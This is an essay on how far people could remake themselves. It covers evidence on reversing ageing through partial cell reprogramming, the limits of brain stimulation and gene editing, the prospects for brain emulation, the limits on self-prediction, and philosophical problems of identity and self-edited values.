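Repair also requires information about the undamaged body. If visitors to a library have put 10,000 books back in the wrong places, staff with a catalogue need only time and energy to restore the order, but without one they cannot know where each book belongs. The scientific dispute about reversing ageing is largely about whether the body still contains information about its undamaged state, and how much.

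Andrei Tarkhov, Kirill Denisov and Peter Fedichev expect severe limits on age reversal. They analysed DNA methylation and the medical records of participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They concluded that ageing involves a huge number of rare, independent changes, each of which moves some small part of the body from one stable state to another. These changes accumulate steadily with age, slowing the body's recovery from stress and raising the risk of disease and death. Because the changes are random and unconnected, they argue, no single treatment could undo more than a few of them.

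They are more hopeful about slowing the changes down, and even speculate that people's risk of death could stop rising with age. If that risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, the average lifespan would be about 1,000 years. Their argument is therefore discouraging mainly for people who are already old.

Researchers who work on cell reprogramming think that ageing cells keep much of the information they had when young. *Chemically induced reprogramming to reverse cellular aging* sets out the information theory of ageing, which holds that cells age mainly because they lose epigenetic information, the methyl tags and other marks that control which genes a cell uses. The DNA sequence stays largely intact. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four added genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Something similar happens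 in every generation, when the egg and sperm of middle-aged parents produce a baby with young cells.

Full reprogramming would be fatal in a living body, because a heart cell that became embryo-like would stop beating and might form a tumour. Researchers therefore try partial reprogramming, which aims to make a cell younger without changing its type. They either switch the reprogramming genes on only briefly or leave out the one most closely linked to cancer and use the other three, called OSK.

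### Experiments on mice

One experiment tested whether disturbing epigenetic marks is enough to cause ageing. Researchers gave mice an enzyme that, for three weeks, cut their DNA at a few times the normal rate and only outside protein-coding regions. Their cells repaired the cuts without causing mutations. *A Mechanistic Theory of Development-Aging Continuity in Humans and Other Mammals* reports that the mice seemed normal at first, but four to six months later their skin, eyes, muscles and brains had aged faster than those of other mice. *The loss of epigenetic information* (Pan, Zhou and Zhang, 2023) reports that OSK could reverse this kind of ageing. The biologists James Timmons and Charles Brenner objected that the cuts might have harmed the mice in other ways, such as by killing cells, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of lost information.

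OSK has also restored some sight in mice. *Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors* describes experiments in which a virus carried the genes into the animals' eyes. Damaged nerve fibres grew back, and vision improved in old mice and in mice with a form of glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve.

The effects on lifespan are mixed. *Partial cellular reprogramming* lists a 33 percent increase in median lifespan for mice with a disease that makes them age very quickly, after researchers switched on all four genes for two days in every seven. But in normal mice, a single two-and-a-half-week course early in life changed neither median nor maximum lifespan.

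Macip, Hasan and colleagues report the most striking result in normal mice in *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes* (2024). They injected the OSK genes into male mice aged 124 weeks, roughly equivalent to 77-year-old people, and switched the genes on every other week. The treated mice lived for a median of another 18.5 weeks, compared with 8.9 weeks for the control mice. They were also less frail, scoring 6 points on a frailty test where the control mice scored 7.5.

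Macip and colleagues describe this as a 109 percent increase in remaining life, but total lifespan rose by only about 7 percent, from 133 weeks to 142.5. The untreated mice received salt solution. A virus without the genes would have been a better comparison, although an earlier study found that such a virus does not change lifespan. Very little OSK reached the brain. All but one of the researchers worked at Rejuvenate Bio, a company that develops gene therapies.

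### Does reprogramming remove damage?

Many claims of age reversal rely on epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from the pattern of methyl tags on DNA. A treatment might lower that estimate without repairing the damage that kills people.

*A generator-matrix model quantifies the limited contribution of measured biomarkers* (2026) tested this possibility with two clocks, using data from reprogrammed human skin cells. The first clock tracks the passing of time, and the second uses sites where changes appear to cause damage. In cells from three donors, the first clock went back by 9.7 years, but the second showed no detectable reversal. With a different reprogramming method and four donors, the first went back by 22.4 years and the second by only 2.6, a change small enough to be due to chance. With so few donors, the test could easily have missed a real effect, and the three-donor experiment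 doesn't rule out even a large reversal on the second clock.

Both clocks may be unreliable for partially reprogrammed cells, because researchers calibrate them on people who have aged normally, and these cells look quite unlike any from those people. *Epistemic uncertainty challenges aging clock reliability in predicting rejuvenation effects* finds that published clocks disagree about such cells and that some show no rejuvenation. Better sight or a longer life is therefore stronger evidence of rejuvenation than a younger clock reading.

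Partial reprogramming also does not correct mutations in the DNA sequence. A University of California San Diego study suggests that mutations and epigenetic changes may be linked, in which case resetting the epigenetic tags would not be enough, according to StudyFinds' *Is anti aging science misguided* (2025).

Even so, the original sequence can be recovered. A typical cell in an old person has a few thousand mutations among about six billion letters of DNA, and most of these mutations differ from cell to cell. Someone who read the DNA of a hundred unrelated cells and took the most common letter at each position would reconstruct the original almost perfectly. A superintelligence could then grow new tissue from corrected cells. This is well beyond present medicine, but it wouldn't violate the second law.

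This method fails for the brain's connections, which store memories, because no other cell has a copy of them. If a disease destroys the connections that held someone's memory of their wedding, doctors might restore the brain to a healthy state, but not necessarily to its previous one. Tarkhov and his colleagues are therefore right that some losses are permanent, although many of the changes that make people ill may be reversible.

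### The first human trial

The first trial of partial reprogramming in people began in 2026. In January, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Life Biosciences, a company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, to test OSK in people with eye diseases (Fortune, 2026). Life Biosciences (2026) announced on 9 June that the first participant had received the treatment. The registry entry, *A Phase 1 Single Dose Study to Evaluate the Safety and Tolerability*, lists a planned enrollment of 18.

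Doctors inject a virus carrying the three genes into one eye, and the participant takes an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on. Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* reports results for three people with glaucoma, none of whom had a serious side effect by day 56. In two of them, at least 28 percent of the points in a visual field test improved by more than 4 decibels, so at those points they could see a light less than half as bright as the dimmest they could see before. The company is now testing three times the dose.

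*Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) describes these results as early signs. That is fair, because the trial had no untreated group, everyone knew who had received the treatment, and glaucoma patients' scores often vary from one test to the next. Scientific American's *World-first* adds that the trial is testing a treatment for a disease, not for ageing as a whole. The eye is also an unusually easy target because it is small, enclosed and easy to reach with a needle.

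### Changing moods and abilities

Doctors can already change some people's moods with electricity. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin wires in the brain and connects them to a battery. The treatment has helped many people with Parkinson's disease to move, but its results for depression are less consistent. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco described a woman whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with a short pulse. Her score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 within twelve days. An earlier trial with 90 patients used constant stimulation at one fixed place. Over six months, 20 percent of those with the current on improved substantially, compared with 17 percent of those with it off.

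The woman's doctors spent days mapping her brain before choosing where to put the wires. Her case suggests that mood can be controlled, but that the way to do it differs from person to person. A superintelligence might be very good at finding the right way for each person. Today's implants can make an existing circuit more or less active, but they cannot add a new skill or a chosen memory.

Adding an ability can be easy if it depends on one gene. Male squirrel monkeys are born unable to tell red from green. In 2009 researchers gave adult males a gene for the light-sensitive pigment they lack, and after some months the monkeys could tell the colours apart, although their brains had developed without red-green vision. Doctors have also begun to correct single genetic faults in people. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby's dangerous liver disease with a gene editor designed for his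 mutation.

Most traits people might want to improve are much more complicated. A study of 5.4 million people found about 12,000 genetic variants linked to height, which together explain about 40 percent of the variation among people of European descent. If all these variants were equally common and equally strong, changing one DNA letter would alter height by about half a millimetre. Making someone seven centimetres taller would take roughly 120 changes. If each change worked 99 percent of the time, only about 30 percent of cells would have all 120.

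Many variants also affect several traits. Those that make people taller tend to reduce the risk of blocked arteries in the heart but raise the risk of an irregular heartbeat. They mostly affect growth, so editing them in an adult would do nothing to bones that have stopped growing. The same is probably true of many genes that shape the brain. Editing embryos would avoid that problem, but parents would be changing their children rather than themselves.

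None of these obstacles is a law of physics. A superintelligence could change the adult brain directly instead of working on genes. But it would still need to know what each change would do, and learning the long-term effects of a change to personality could take decades of observation.

### Copying a mind into a computer

Whole brain emulation would make a mind much easier to change. It would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings in software. If the software thought and felt as the original person did, it could keep backups, run faster on more hardware, and undo changes it disliked. It could also test a change on a copy first, although the copy would be a person too and might object.

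Emulation assumes that a mind can run on something other than living tissue, as Dyson assumed for his endless thinkers. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. Even if it were, the person who was scanned might not feel that they had gained anything if they were still in the same ageing body.

In 2026 the technology for mapping and simulating brains is still very far from being able to handle a human one. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simplified simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons were involved in feeding and grooming. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, made from 1.6 million gigabytes of images. A human brain is about 1.2 million times the size of that sample, so imaging one at the same level of detail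 would produce around two trillion gigabytes.

A wiring diagram of the brain is also not enough to emulate a person. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986. In 2023 a team at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread in ways the map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. An emulation would need to capture how strong each connection is, how it responds to these chemicals and how it changes with experience.

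Automated industry could handle the quantity of data, and known physics does not forbid a detailed enough scan, but nobody yet knows how much detail is enough.

### Why no mind can fully predict itself

Even an emulation that could read all its own data would face limits on how completely it could know itself. These limits apply to any system, and greater intelligence does not remove them.

One limit is that no observer can distinguish every possible state of a system that contains the observer, as the philosopher Thomas Breuer proved in 1995. For a simple case, suppose a machine has three switches, and so eight possible states, and uses one switch to record the state of the whole machine. That switch has only two positions, so it cannot distinguish all eight states. Using more switches for the record does not solve the problem unless the whole machine becomes the record, which leaves nothing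 to read it or act on it.

A mind can still know its own design despite this limit. A short computer program can print its own complete text, and a person can read a textbook about brains. The limit applies to a complete record of one's present state, and making the record also changes that state.

Another limit is that a machine cannot always predict its own choices. Suppose a machine predicts at 11:59 whether it will press the left or the right button at noon, and it is built to press the one it did not predict. Its prediction will always be wrong, and a larger memory or a faster processor would not help.

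In mathematical terms, let f(p) be what the machine does after making prediction p. A correct prediction needs

f(p) = p

and for this machine no value of p satisfies the equation. For someone less contrary, there may be a solution. Imagine a person who eats 100 grams of chocolate if they expect to eat none, and half a gram less for every gram they expect to eat. A prediction of 100 grams would be wrong, because they would then eat only 50. But a prediction of about 67 grams would come true.

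The physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay made a similar argument about free will in 1960. He argued that even if a brain is deterministic and an outsider can predict exactly what someone will choose, the prediction does not bind that person, because believing it would change the brain state on which it was based. The physicist David Wolpert later proved related limits for any device that makes predictions about a universe containing it. He also showed that two such devices cannot each predict everything about the other.

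These results rule out only the literal claim that someone could know everything about themselves at every moment and foresee the result of every change. An outside observer, or a faster copy of the same mind, could predict the machine's choice perfectly as long as it kept the prediction secret. A mind could study a backup of itself from last week in complete detail. It could also predict most of its own behaviour, since people rarely set out to defy their own predictions. A mind does not need complete self-knowledge to change itself, just as a surgeon does not need to know the position of every atom in a patient.

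### Wishes that conflict with each other

Some wishes people have about themselves conflict, so no technology could satisfy them all. Nobody can know how every story ends and still be surprised by an ending. Someone who wants to grieve deeply for a friend and also never suffer must give up one wish.

Autopotency also conflicts with itself. Suppose a climber wants Everest to be truly dangerous. Astral Codex Ten mentions Bostrom's suggestion of zones without utopia's helpful machines, and asks what should happen if a climber there falls into a crevasse, regrets the choice and begs for rescue. If rescue comes, the danger was never real, but if it does not, the climber has lost the power to change their situation at will. Similarly, a person who can delete any desire at any moment cannot make a promise that depends on keeping a desire unless they first give up that power.

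### Would the result still be the same person?

Changes can also be so great that the person who wanted them no longer exists. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a range of operations, each replacing slightly more of a person's cells, the largest of which would leave someone with the body and mind of Greta Garbo. The patient would clearly survive the smallest operation but not the largest, yet it is hard to believe that any single cell makes the difference. Parfit concluded that the question "Will it still be me?" sometimes has no answer, and that what matters is how much of a person's memories, character and intentions continues.

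Parfit also considered division, as when a machine makes two perfect copies of someone and destroys the original. The copies cannot both be that person, since they are two different people. But it seems odd to say the original has died, when making only one copy would have counted as survival. He thought such cases showed that identity itself matters less than people suppose. Someone who accepts this will worry less about emulation but still have reason to worry about large edits.

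In *Letter from Utopia*, written in the voice of a possible future self, Bostrom (2008) replies that even a profound transformation can be gradual, and compares it to a baby growing into an adult. The letter recommends three such transformations, to secure life, expand the mind and increase well-being. It advises people to build themselves up without crushing their "cores". It also calls any death before the heat death of the universe premature if life is good, so even this future self does not expect to outlast the supply of free energy.

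The comparison with childhood is a good answer to the fear that any great change is a kind of death, because few adults mourn the three-year-old they once were. But gradual change can still leave nothing of the original person. Someone who keeps 99 percent of their memories and character each year will have 37 percent of the originals left after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries. Vinge worried similarly about what a mind that kept growing would have in common with its earlier self.

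In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom said that people's goals and their ideas of themselves depend on their present circumstances, so imagining a very different life can feel like imagining somebody else's. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticises him, calling it a fantasy that humans could live in a solved universe and keep the biology and desires they evolved with. If both points are right, anyone who used autopotency fully would have to accept becoming, at least in part, somebody else.

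### Who judges the new values?

People usually judge a change by whether it gives them more of what they value. That test stops working when the change is to the values themselves, because nearly any edit can pass if the edited mind is the judge. Someone who edited their mind to care only about counting blades of grass would be delighted with the change, since it would leave them free to count grass all day, even if the prospect would have horrified them before the edit.

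Letting the earlier self decide does not fully solve the problem. Someone who cares deeply about honesty might accept caring 5 percent less about it in exchange for an easier social life. That slightly less honest person might then accept another 5 percent reduction. After twenty such steps, each approved by the person who took it, only 36 percent of the original concern would remain, a result the first person would never have agreed to.

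In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a real case, a man of 62 with severe Parkinson's disease. When his brain implant was on he could move, but he became manic and ran up serious debts. When it was off he was calm and able to make decisions, but confined to bed. While the implant was off, his doctors asked him to choose, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors had to decide which version of him to ask, and they could not have settled that by measuring his brain.

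Bostrom offers several replies, though none is a complete standard. His *Letter from Utopia* warns that "all emotions have a function" and advises people to go easy on redesigning their feelings until they are wise enough to do it well. The letter also describes utopians who keep some imperfections to honour their past wishes and commitments. These commitments would give an edited mind a standard, but only for as long as it still cared about them.

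He is more relaxed about changing tastes. Astral Codex Ten's review describes his suggestion that people who had lived long enough to run out of interesting art could slightly change what they found interesting. That seems harmless for art, but it would be troubling for moral values, because someone who ran out of ways to be good could change their idea of goodness in the same way. The review asks how people could confess and atone if they could edit out their sinfulness.

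Bostrom's broadest reply is that a life can go well without a practical struggle to give it purpose. In Hammerton's account, Bostrom argues that people in such a world could have intense experiences of beauty, take on challenges that AI designed for them, and find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good, even if they no longer produced any of it. Hammerton finds the discussion valuable but points out that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh these goods against one another. Someone about to edit their own values would need such an explanation to decide, for example, how much loss of attachment to their family a given gain in pleasure would justify.

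A society could require a trial period, after which both the earlier and the later self had to approve the change. Emulations could do this by keeping a backup of the earlier self and waking it to judge the result. The rule would block the edit that produced the grass counter, but it would also block some real improvements, since a bigot might reject a more generous future self. If the two selves disagreed, someone would have to decide which to keep running.
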